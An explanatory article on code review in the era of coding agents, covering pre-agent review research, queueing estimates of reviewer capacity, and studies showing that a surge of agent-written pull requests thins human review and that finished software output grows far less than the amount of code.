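# Human review of agent-generated pull requests and the review bottleneck

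## How code review worked before coding agents

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to software before it takes effect. This is the norm at large software companies and in most sizeable open-source projects. For decades, how fast people could write code also limited how much there was to review. Coding agents, which write and edit code from plain-language instructions, have loosened that limit, and more changes now wait for review. Whether human reviewers can keep up, and what a team loses if they can't, depends a good deal on what review accomplished before agents. Researchers at Microsoft, Google and several universities had already studied that, and their results are the baseline for later work.

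### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop adds sales tax to each item in a basket and rounds each result, which makes some totals a cent too high. A developer finds the cause and rewrites the function to round once, at the end. The developer makes this change in a separate copy of the shop's shared codebase, so customers see no difference yet.

The developer opens a pull request to get the fix into the shared codebase. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, submitted for checking with a short description of what changed and why. (The name comes from the code-hosting site GitHub. Meta calls it a diff.) The submitter is the person responsible for the change, who either opened the pull request or directed the agent that wrote it. Before agents, the submitter had nearly always written the code as well.

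First, software automatically builds the program, runs its tests and scans the code for known kinds of mistakes. Programmers call these checks continuous integration. Here one test fails because it still expects the old total, and the developer corrects the test.

A reviewer, usually a colleague who knows that part of the code, opens the pull request and compares the old and new lines side by side. The reviewer comments on one line to ask what happens with refunds, which the same function handles as negative amounts. The developer hadn't thought of refunds, so they add a case and a test for them and upload a new version. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) traced this process at Google and found that over 80% of changes there needed at most one such round of comments and fixes.

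A reviewer who is satisfied with the change approves it, which records that it may be merged. Google's review tool marks approval as "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Merging, the last step, adds the change to the shared codebase (Meta calls this "landing"). Some tools merge automatically once the required approvals and checks are in place. If the change later proves wrong, someone submits a revert, which is another change that undoes it.

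The reviewer could also have approved without writing anything. The log looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully or not at all.

### How an agent's changes reach the queue

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, edit them, run commands and read the results. It repeats these steps until the task appears to be done. An agent-generated pull request is one whose code an agent wrote mostly or wholly, whoever submitted it. Some developers direct an agent and submit the result under their own name, while some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts.

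Meta's RACER works in the second way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes how developers give it well-defined chores, such as removing dead code or moving a program to a new framework. Each kind of chore has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions and constraints. RACER writes the change in an isolated environment, runs verification steps and submits the diff for a person to review. The reviewer comments on lines as they would with a colleague, and RACER revises the code. At the time of the study, it was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. In maintenance mode, it also finds the problems, creates the tasks and assigns the reviewers.

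### From meetings to comment threads

Systematic code review began as a meeting. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure he had developed at IBM. A good team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the coder and a tester. They each studied the material alone and then met. A reader, usually the coder, explained every piece of logic at least once while the others asked questions. When a question exposed an error, the moderator wrote it down and the meeting moved on. The group was not allowed to redesign the program or look for solutions during the meeting. Afterwards, the author fixed the errors and the moderator made sure that every issue was resolved.

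This process was deliberately slow. For operating-system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 in the meeting. Sessions lasted two hours at most because teams found fewer errors after that. The whole procedure took a team of four about 90 to 100 person-hours. Fagan justified it on the grounds that fixing an error early cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as fixing it near the end of a project.

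His best-known result comes from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business application of 4,439 statements and held inspections of both the design and the code. The inspections caught 82% of all the errors ever found in the program. Unit testing caught the other 18%, and neither acceptance testing nor six months of use revealed any more. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted. These results are weak evidence for inspections in general, because they come from one small program and the time saved is measured against a forecast. Unlike most later research, though, the study counted the errors that review missed.

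Few organisations kept holding inspection meetings. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites an estimate that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time an inspection took from start to finish. Open-source contributors around the world sent their changes to mailing lists instead, and most large projects worked that way until the late 2000s. Dedicated tools then made the process more orderly. Microsoft had CodeFlow, Google had Critique and Facebook had Phabricator, while other projects used the open-source Gerrit or GitHub's pull requests. Sadowski and colleagues characterise modern review as informal, tool-based, asynchronous and focused on changes. Reviewers read the new code, rather than the whole program, when they have time.

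Lightweight review dropped the meeting and much of Fagan's discipline. Reviewers don't have to prepare, follow a checklist or keep to a reading speed, so review takes far less effort, but how closely they read is up to them. They may also propose a better design, which Fagan's moderator would have cut short.

### What people expect from review, and what they get

Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft is the classic comparison of why programmers review code and what their reviews produce. They watched 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams carry out reviews, interviewed them, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code was the top motive for 39%. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% proposed code improvements such as clearer naming or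 the removal of unused code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with logic, mostly simple mistakes like a missed corner case, and only five dealt with security.

The sample came from discussion threads with at least two comments, so it excluded remarks that the author fixed without replying, and it couldn't capture conversations in person. Even so, the interviews were consistent with it. Reviewers said that their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Survey respondents rated defect-finding as the task that needs the most understanding, and 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change's purpose can still comment on its formatting, and several interviewees complained that colleagues did this.

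*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions, also from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can change the code later. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and gives no sample sizes. Its more useful finding may be that comments improve as reviewers gain experience with the code. Developers judged only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of it. The share rose to about 67% by the reviewer's third time reviewing that part, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

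The title overstates the findings. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, from Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. If a change has three bugs, and a reviewer flags all three and adds seventeen comments about style, only 15% of the comments are about defects, even though the reviewer missed none. Fagan could calculate a detection rate because Aetna counted the errors that surfaced later. Neither Microsoft study had such a count, but they do show that most review comments are about something other than bugs.

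Google originally adopted code review to keep its code maintainable, according to Sadowski and colleagues' interview with the early employee who introduced the practice. The aim was to make developers write code that others could understand, and catching bugs was a welcome extra. In a survey that asked Google engineers about one of their recent changes, only 2 of 44 said the review comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that review at Google is valuable.

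Review also spreads knowledge. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees brought up learning without being asked about it. Newcomers pick up conventions from comments on their code, and reviewers find out what is changing around them. At Google, developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited, and the additional files were ones they had reviewed.

The last purpose is shared responsibility. Managers at Microsoft wanted more than one person to know each part of the code, and wanted nobody to be able to change it in secret. Google's rules normally require an owner of the code to approve each change. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that automating all of review would look inevitable if it only found defects. Even if a tool found every bug, relying on it alone would mean that nobody on the team except the author had seen the change.

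### Reviewed code and later defects

Comments are an indirect measure. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined whether well-reviewed code had fewer defects after release. They studied four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects developers fixed in the six months after release. They fitted regression models that controlled for size, complexity, earlier defects and the number of authors.

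Review coverage, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed, had a significant link with defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect for a typical component if coverage was below 60%, and at least two if coverage was below 6%. But 222 of the 254 components with defects in that release had full coverage, meaning every change had been reviewed.

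So the researchers examined how people had reviewed the components with full coverage. They measured three shares of changes: those that only the author had approved, those that went through without discussion, and those approved faster than 200 lines an hour, which they treated as hasty. Changes without discussion were significantly linked to more defects in all three releases that had enough data. Hasty review was significantly linked to more defects in one release, and self-approval in another. The paper's most quoted number, up to five additional defects, comes from Qt 5.0.0 components that had close to no review, with authors approving at least 84% of changes themselves.

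These are correlations, and a rushed team may both skip discussion and write worse code because it is rushed. The models explain between about a fifth and under half of the variation in defects, and the figures are worst cases because every predicted count was rounded up to a whole defect. The direction is consistent, though, and *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, a follow-up by the same group (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), found that reviewers' expertise in the subject is also significantly linked to quality. Coverage is the easiest of these for a team under pressure to keep up, but it was the weaker signal.

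### How much to read, and how fast

The 200-line threshold is one of many limits long proposed for how fast reviewers should work. The best-known come from Cisco Systems, where 50 developers working on a teleconferencing product reviewed every change for ten months, up to May 2006. Smart Bear Software, which made their review tool, analysed the lines, hours and defects that the tool logged for 2,500 reviews. CMCrossroads published a summary, and Jason Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) gives the full account.

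Reviewers at Cisco logged far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review went above 200 lines, and Smart Bear set 400 lines as the absolute maximum. It advised reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

One reason for caution about these numbers is that the company that published them was selling the tool, a concern that *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* raises at the outset. A more serious problem is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Large changes often include bulk edits with few defects to find, which alone would lower the number found per line. The reviews also covered 3.2 million lines, or about 1,280 each on average, so most of that code probably went through in reviews well above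 the recommended size. Tired or hurried reviewers almost certainly find fewer defects, but the exact cut-offs are rules of thumb.

| Source | Setting | Reading speed | Amount at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Operating-system code, in a meeting | 150 lines an hour | Two hours at most |
| Fagan | Aetna's business program, in a meeting | 539 statements an hour | No separate figure |
| CMCrossroads | Changes at Cisco | At most 300–500 lines an hour | 200–400 lines, 60–90 minutes |
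| McIntosh and colleagues | Open-source changes | Above 200 lines an hour counts as hasty | No limit |
| Sadowski and colleagues | Changes at Google | No figure | Median change of 24 lines |

Fagan's two rows differ by a factor of more than three, even though they come from the same paper and the same method. The kind of code affects review speed at least as much as the reviewer does, so a single speed limit for all changes was always a simplification.

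Google avoided much of the problem by keeping changes small. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016, along with 12 interviews and the survey. The median change touched 24 lines, which takes about seven minutes to read at 200 lines an hour, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The median review took under four hours in total, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft projects. Google is an unusual case, with strict expectations about quick replies and tools that support them. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues reported in 2015 that the median wait was about 24 hours and that each developer spent six hours a week reviewing, and they called the process expensive.

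### The assumptions that agents disturb

All of this research assumed that the author understands the change, and review depended heavily on that understanding. When Microsoft's reviewers couldn't follow something, they asked, and in 20% to 40% of cases they went to talk to the author in person. At Cisco, authors annotated their own changes before about 15% of reviews, and reviewers then found hardly any defects in them. Smart Bear checked 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code. A submitter who has only skimmed an agent's work can't offer either kind of help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company, lists poor stewardship by authors among the new burdens on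 reviewers. One small sign is that 31% of those who answered the question agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. Interviewees attributed this partly to a weaker sense of ownership.

Writing a change also used to take longer than reading it. The median developer at Google wrote about three changes a week, reviewed four, and spent 2.6 hours reviewing, so the same people could both write the code and review it. The difference was smaller for unfamiliar or difficult code, judging by Fagan's figure of 90 to 100 person-hours. An agent can now produce a change in minutes, but reviewers read no faster than before. Newman and colleagues, like Adams and colleagues at Meta, start from the observation that code now arrives faster than people can review it.

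Finally, reviewers used an author's record to decide how closely to look, and some evidence supported this. In every model that McIntosh and colleagues built in 2014, components with more minor authors (people who had made fewer than 5% of a component's changes) had more defects. Google's developers typically received more than twice as many comments per change in their first year as they did later. Some open-source projects let trusted members merge first and have their work reviewed afterwards. With agents, a pull request under a trusted developer's name may contain code that the developer did not write, and an agent's own account can cover very different kinds of work. Meta has responded by keeping a separate record for each RACER runbook. If two runbooks make identical changes, the change from the runbook with a history of reverts goes to a human reviewer, while the other can land without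 human review.

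## Working out whether reviewers can keep up

A team can estimate whether its reviewers will keep up by comparing review load with review capacity. Review load is the number or size of pull requests each reviewer has to check in a given time. Review capacity is the amount of change the available reviewers can check in that time at a stated depth. The depth must be stated because any team can raise its capacity by reading less carefully.

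### Estimating capacity

The simplest way to estimate review capacity is to divide the hours available for review by the hours each pull request takes. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of handing review to agents, puts review at 10–15% of working hours for developers at large organisations. Ten developers who each work 40 hours a week and spend an eighth of that on review have 50 review hours a week between them, or 10 hours a day. If a typical pull request takes an hour to review, including a second look after fixes, they can review 10 pull requests a day.

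Both inputs can change. Research that Houck cites found that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, and at that rate the same team could check fewer than six pull requests a day. Agents may also make each pull request take longer to review. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated a software team on the assumption that AI-written changes are 50% larger and take 30% longer to check than human changes of the same size. Together, these assumptions make each review about 1.7 times as long, which would cut a capacity of 10 pull requests a day to just under six. Nobody has measured these values directly, so a team would do better to time its own reviews.

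The number of past approvals is a poor guide to how much reviewers can handle. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where engineers' accounts gave a median of 6.5 approvals a day, counting only days with at least one approval. One engineer explained that an agent read the code first and that they then checked its findings. The log records only the approval, so the figure doesn't show how much code these engineers could have read themselves.

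### Why delays start before the queue is full

Once a team has both numbers, a formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the expected delay:

average time in the queue and under review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 10 pull requests per working day and 8 arrive, the average delay is 1/(10 − 8), or half a working day. With 9.5 arrivals a day, the average delay is two working days, so 19% more pull requests make it four times as long. With 12 arrivals a day, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing by two pull requests a day, reaching 40 after 20 working days.

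| Arrivals a day | Capacity in use | Average time in the queue and under review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | 120% | No stable average | Grows by 2 a day |

Delays build up even when reviewers are below full capacity, because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers with nothing to do on Tuesday can't save that time for a rush on Wednesday. The less slack they have, the longer each rush takes to clear, and the next one often starts before they have finished.

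The formula assumes that pull requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the team works through a single queue in order, like one reviewer with everyone's combined speed. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that nobody hurries when the queue gets long. Real teams break all of these assumptions. When an agent opens twenty pull requests overnight, waits are longer than the formula predicts. The formula is also too optimistic for quiet teams, because one person still needs a certain time to read a change, however many colleagues are free. But the steep rise in waiting time near full capacity doesn't depend on these details.

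Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for other patterns of review time:

average wait before review starts = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). For exponential times c² is 1, so the middle factor is also 1. At 9.5 arrivals the wait is 0.95/0.05 × 0.1, or 1.9 days, and adding the tenth of a day for the review itself gives the same two days as before. The wait would halve if every review took equally long, making c² zero, and would double if a few very long reviews raised c² to 3. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI-assisted work to follow this second pattern, because most drafts pass quickly but a few contain errors that escape review and take hours to repair later.

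In Alenezi's simulation, faster coding helped only when reviewers had time to spare. The simulated team has eight developers, who start a new change as soon as they finish the last one. With two reviewers, the average wait for review rose from 2.8 working hours to 72 when AI wrote all the code. When AI wrote three quarters of it, the median time from commit to release rose by 10%. In a version with four reviewers, smaller changes and stronger tests, that time fell by 13%. The exact figures depend on the assumed inputs.

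### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for uncapped use of AI coding tools, mainly the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's agent Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, released in July 2026 and revised in November) analyses the company's internal records.

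The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers took up AI at different times, so the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing each person's monthly output before and after they first used a tool. Developers who never adopted one served as a comparison group to account for changes affecting everyone, such as the pressure of the target itself. These estimates include only the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never adopted. Developers chose when to start, so the keenest may have changed other habits in the same month. However, adopters' output was flat before they started, which makes it less likely that they were already speeding up.

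Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate by He and colleagues for the part linked to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times for a given developer. Two stricter methods gave even smaller average effects, neither of them significant at the 5% level. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it.

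Pull requests got larger, even though developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, which would have made each review easier. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

Across the company, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. A team can handle that load and still review as thoroughly only if its reviewers were using less than half of their capacity before.

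### What gave way

The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the company didn't end up with an ever-growing backlog. But people changed how they reviewed pull requests and whether they reviewed them at all.

Human review coverage fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals, where a person approved without commenting, stayed at about half. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough count:

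| Human review | Of every 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, hardly more than the number of reviewers did. Silent approvals about tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that the company had little room to expand the kind of review that takes the most effort. It doesn't prove that people stopped reading, because some silent approvals follow a careful reading.

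After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the label. The comparison relies on the company's own labelling, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that their size doesn't capture.

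The overall merge delay fell after peaking in 2025 because more changes bypassed the slow review queue, so the fall did not show that the queue had recovered. At that peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. For pull requests with a substantive review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

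### What the stable revert rate leaves open

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who adopted AI, which suggests that thinner review did not let many more faulty changes through. He and colleagues also looked for repairs, and found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-labelled change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general.

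This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how the researchers read it, but it can't rule out slower or less visible damage. A revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Developers often write a fix instead, and bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

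The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts grows. A team that goes from 2 reverts in 100 pull requests to 5 in 300 has a lower revert rate but more than twice as many failures to deal with. At this company, reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times. Some harm, such as code that is hard to modify or a security hole that nobody has found, may not lead to a revert for years. Because people are reading less of the code, fewer of them are in a position to notice these problems.

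The researchers chose this company because conditions there were unusually favourable to AI, so its growth is probably near the upper end. Pressure on reviewers is much more widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 77.8% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though a company that sells AI review sponsored the survey. Houck notes that the number of diffs per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year.

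### Four ways to close the gap

When arrivals exceed capacity, a team can add reviewers, make review faster, review less closely or take in fewer changes.

Adding reviewers is the most direct solution. For the team with 12 arrivals and a capacity of 10, three more people reviewing at the same rate would bring the average delay down to one day. But new developers usually write code too, and with agents they write a lot of it. At the company He and colleagues studied, total volume grew 3.1 times and output per developer about 2.1 times, which implies that the number of developers grew about 1.5 times. The number of reviewers grew by about as much, so hiring didn't change the ratio of developers to reviewers. New reviewers also need time to learn the code before their comments are much use, as the Microsoft research found. The alternative is for existing staff to spend more hours on review,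 which few want to do unless their employer gives them time for it. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study rated organisational support and resources for review among the most useful strategies.

Teams that want faster review usually give reviewers an AI tool. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 3,937 open-source projects, comparing 689 maintainers who started using it with others who hadn't. At any given moment, an average-sized pull request with a Copilot review was about 16% more likely to merge than a comparable one without, though the advantage was smaller for larger changes. Maintainers who adopted the tool also reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left 14% more comments on each. Some of that increase may have come from busier projects rather than the tool, because maintainers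 chose when to adopt it and may have been more likely to do so as their projects got busier.

Under the queue formula, extra arrivals can undo most of the benefit of extra capacity. A team that receives 9.5 pull requests per working day and can review 10 has an average delay of two days. Raising capacity by 10% cuts the delay to two thirds of a day, but if arrivals also grow by 10%, it returns to 1.8 days. In Newman and colleagues' survey, respondents who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, which is consistent with this effect.

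Review can become shallower without anyone deciding that it should. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response to a long queue, because every minute spent on one change delays all the others. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above a threshold. The threshold is the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of review's effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. A busier queue raises the cost of time, and so raises the threshold. In one numerical example, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so a draft with a 20% chance of containing an error would no longer be checked.

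The time saved is smaller than it looks, because errors that reviewers miss have to be fixed later. In another of their examples, reviewers spend half an hour on each draft, but 15% of drafts come back and take about 2.3 hours each to fix. This brings the average to 0.85 hours per draft.

Open-source AI research projects, outside the company that He and colleagues studied, show signs of thinner review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had dropped to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Longer changes would lower this measure even if people wrote as many comments as before. The share of non-AI pull requests with a human review held at about 80%, so tracking only whether pull requests were reviewed would have shown no change for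 that group.

The remaining option is to limit what comes in. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers which practices they had changed, 45% of the 200 substantive answers described such limits. Reviewers asked for smaller changes, wanted an agreed issue before any code, or refused to start until a submission met basic conditions. In June 2026, GitHub began letting open-source maintainers cap how many pull requests each outside contributor can have open at once, including those opened by the contributor's agents (*How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, GitHub, 2026). A contributor who reaches the cap can't open another until one is closed or merged, so no single contributor can build up an endless backlog. However, the cap doesn't limit how many people contribute, and it doesn't apply to anyone with write access, which usually includes a company's own developers.

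## What more code has done to finished output

A feature may need ten merged pull requests before customers can use it, and some pull requests only fix earlier ones. So although developers at the company He and colleagues studied merged about twice as many pull requests, the company may not have finished twice as much software. Two groups of economists measured finished output on a larger scale, and both found that it grew far less than code did. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the internal records of hundreds of firms and attribute the gap to code review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through their public projects on GitHub and attribute the gap to the later stages that people still carry out, including review. The gap is well supported, but its cause is harder to establish.

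### Comparing firms that adopted agents at different times

Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity, calendars, staff lists, AI tool use and entries from Jira, where teams list each feature or fix they are working on as an "issue". The researchers use resolved issues as their main measure of output because a team resolves an issue only once its code is running in production.

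Chen and Stratton make a staggered comparison like He and colleagues did, but between firms rather than developers. If one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in September, the second firm roughly shows what would have happened at the first between March and September without agents.

The method works only if the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the security checks, legal approval and pilots involved in buying software take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But a well-run firm might both buy sooner and grow faster. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing firms whose GitHub Copilot contracts went through review earlier or later, but it studies hiring and employment rather than code review.

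Chen and Stratton released one version of their paper in August 2026 and a revised version on November 14. The revised version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents (November version) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
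| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

By these estimates, firms now open about 19% more pull requests for every issue they resolve.

The August version, which covered 718 firms up to March 2026, found no significant rise in resolved issues and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. That result led to headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The November estimate is above 12%, so "not more software" is now too strong. The newer data cover five more months, when agents were better, but the set of firms also changed, and either could explain the difference.

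### More people reviewing, and longer reviews

In the November version, pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took about 59% longer. A higher volume of equally good pull requests would lengthen the wait, but it wouldn't obviously make each review take so much longer. The changes or the way people reviewed them must also have been different.

Firms also moved people from writing code to checking it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, so review labour per pull request rose by about 6%. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, silent approvals tripled. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's paper. Woodruff also points out that firms that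 pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. An average across 655 firms also doesn't show whether some review more carefully while others have nearly stopped reviewing.

Moving more people to review may not help much in the short run. Reviewers who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software. This fits the older finding from Microsoft that reviewers' comments become more useful as they get to know the code. But the percentage doesn't prove that reviewers from elsewhere would do worse, because teams may choose familiar colleagues out of habit or to follow ownership rules.

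### From lines of code to releases

In a paper dated May 27, 2026, Demirer and colleagues studied individual developers rather than firms. They looked at autocomplete tools that suggest code as a developer types, interactive agents that a developer supervises, and autonomous agents that return a finished pull request. They identified when people adopted these tools by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use.

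The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had not adopted the tool and had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people who secretly use AI too. Requiring similar activity matters because developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. As a further check, they applied the same method to two coding products without AI and found very small effects.

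The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with using none.

| Stage | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for lines of code is far above Chen and Stratton's 44%. One reason is that Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its developers rarely use the tools. Another is that Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%.

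Most of the decline in this table happens before a reviewer would normally get involved. The multiple falls by a factor of about seven between lines of code and pull requests, and by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases. The researchers also counted only code on each project's main branch (its shared codebase), which had already got past any review, so code stuck in a review queue can't explain why those lines led to so few releases.

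The stages also cover different groups of developers. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The estimate for releases covers 7,335 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, compared with 57,377 for commits. Since AI had larger effects on the commits of less active developers, some of the decline may come from measuring more established developers at the last stage.

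### Why eight times the code can give 26% more output

Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a team with this elasticity would use only about 2.5% more code per unit of human effort. At an elasticity of zero, the two would have to stay in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines.

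Economists often describe this relationship with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on code and human work, it is:

output = (½ × code^ρ + ½ × human work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

An elasticity of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. Suppose a team starts with one unit of code, one unit of human work and one unit of output. If agents then produce eight units of code while human work stays the same, the sum in the brackets is ½ × 1/512 + ½, or about 0.501. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26, so output rises by only 26%.

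| Code | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the code gives most of the possible gain, and beyond eight units, more code adds almost nothing. At that point, doubling human work doubles output. With an elasticity of 1, by contrast, eight times the code would give 2.8 times the output even if human work stayed the same.

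Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but they are not the researchers' estimates. The researchers' full model also links several stages of this kind. Human work in the model includes coordination and design decisions as well as review. The model assumes that an agent's output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, so it can't be used to test whether human review is necessary. The elasticity of 0.25 measures how quickly the gains shrink from stage to stage, but it doesn't identify which human task causes this.

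### Is review really the limit?

Review is the bottleneck if adding review capacity alone would let a team finish more software. The direct test would be to give some teams more reviewers and compare their output with that of other teams. Neither group of researchers did this, so the claim that review is the bottleneck rests on where delays appeared.

For firms, that case is fairly strong. Review took longer and required more labour just as coding became more productive. Firms might instead have finished little more because they cut staff, but the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant change in employment. It ruled out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, although its estimate for engineers alone was much less precise.

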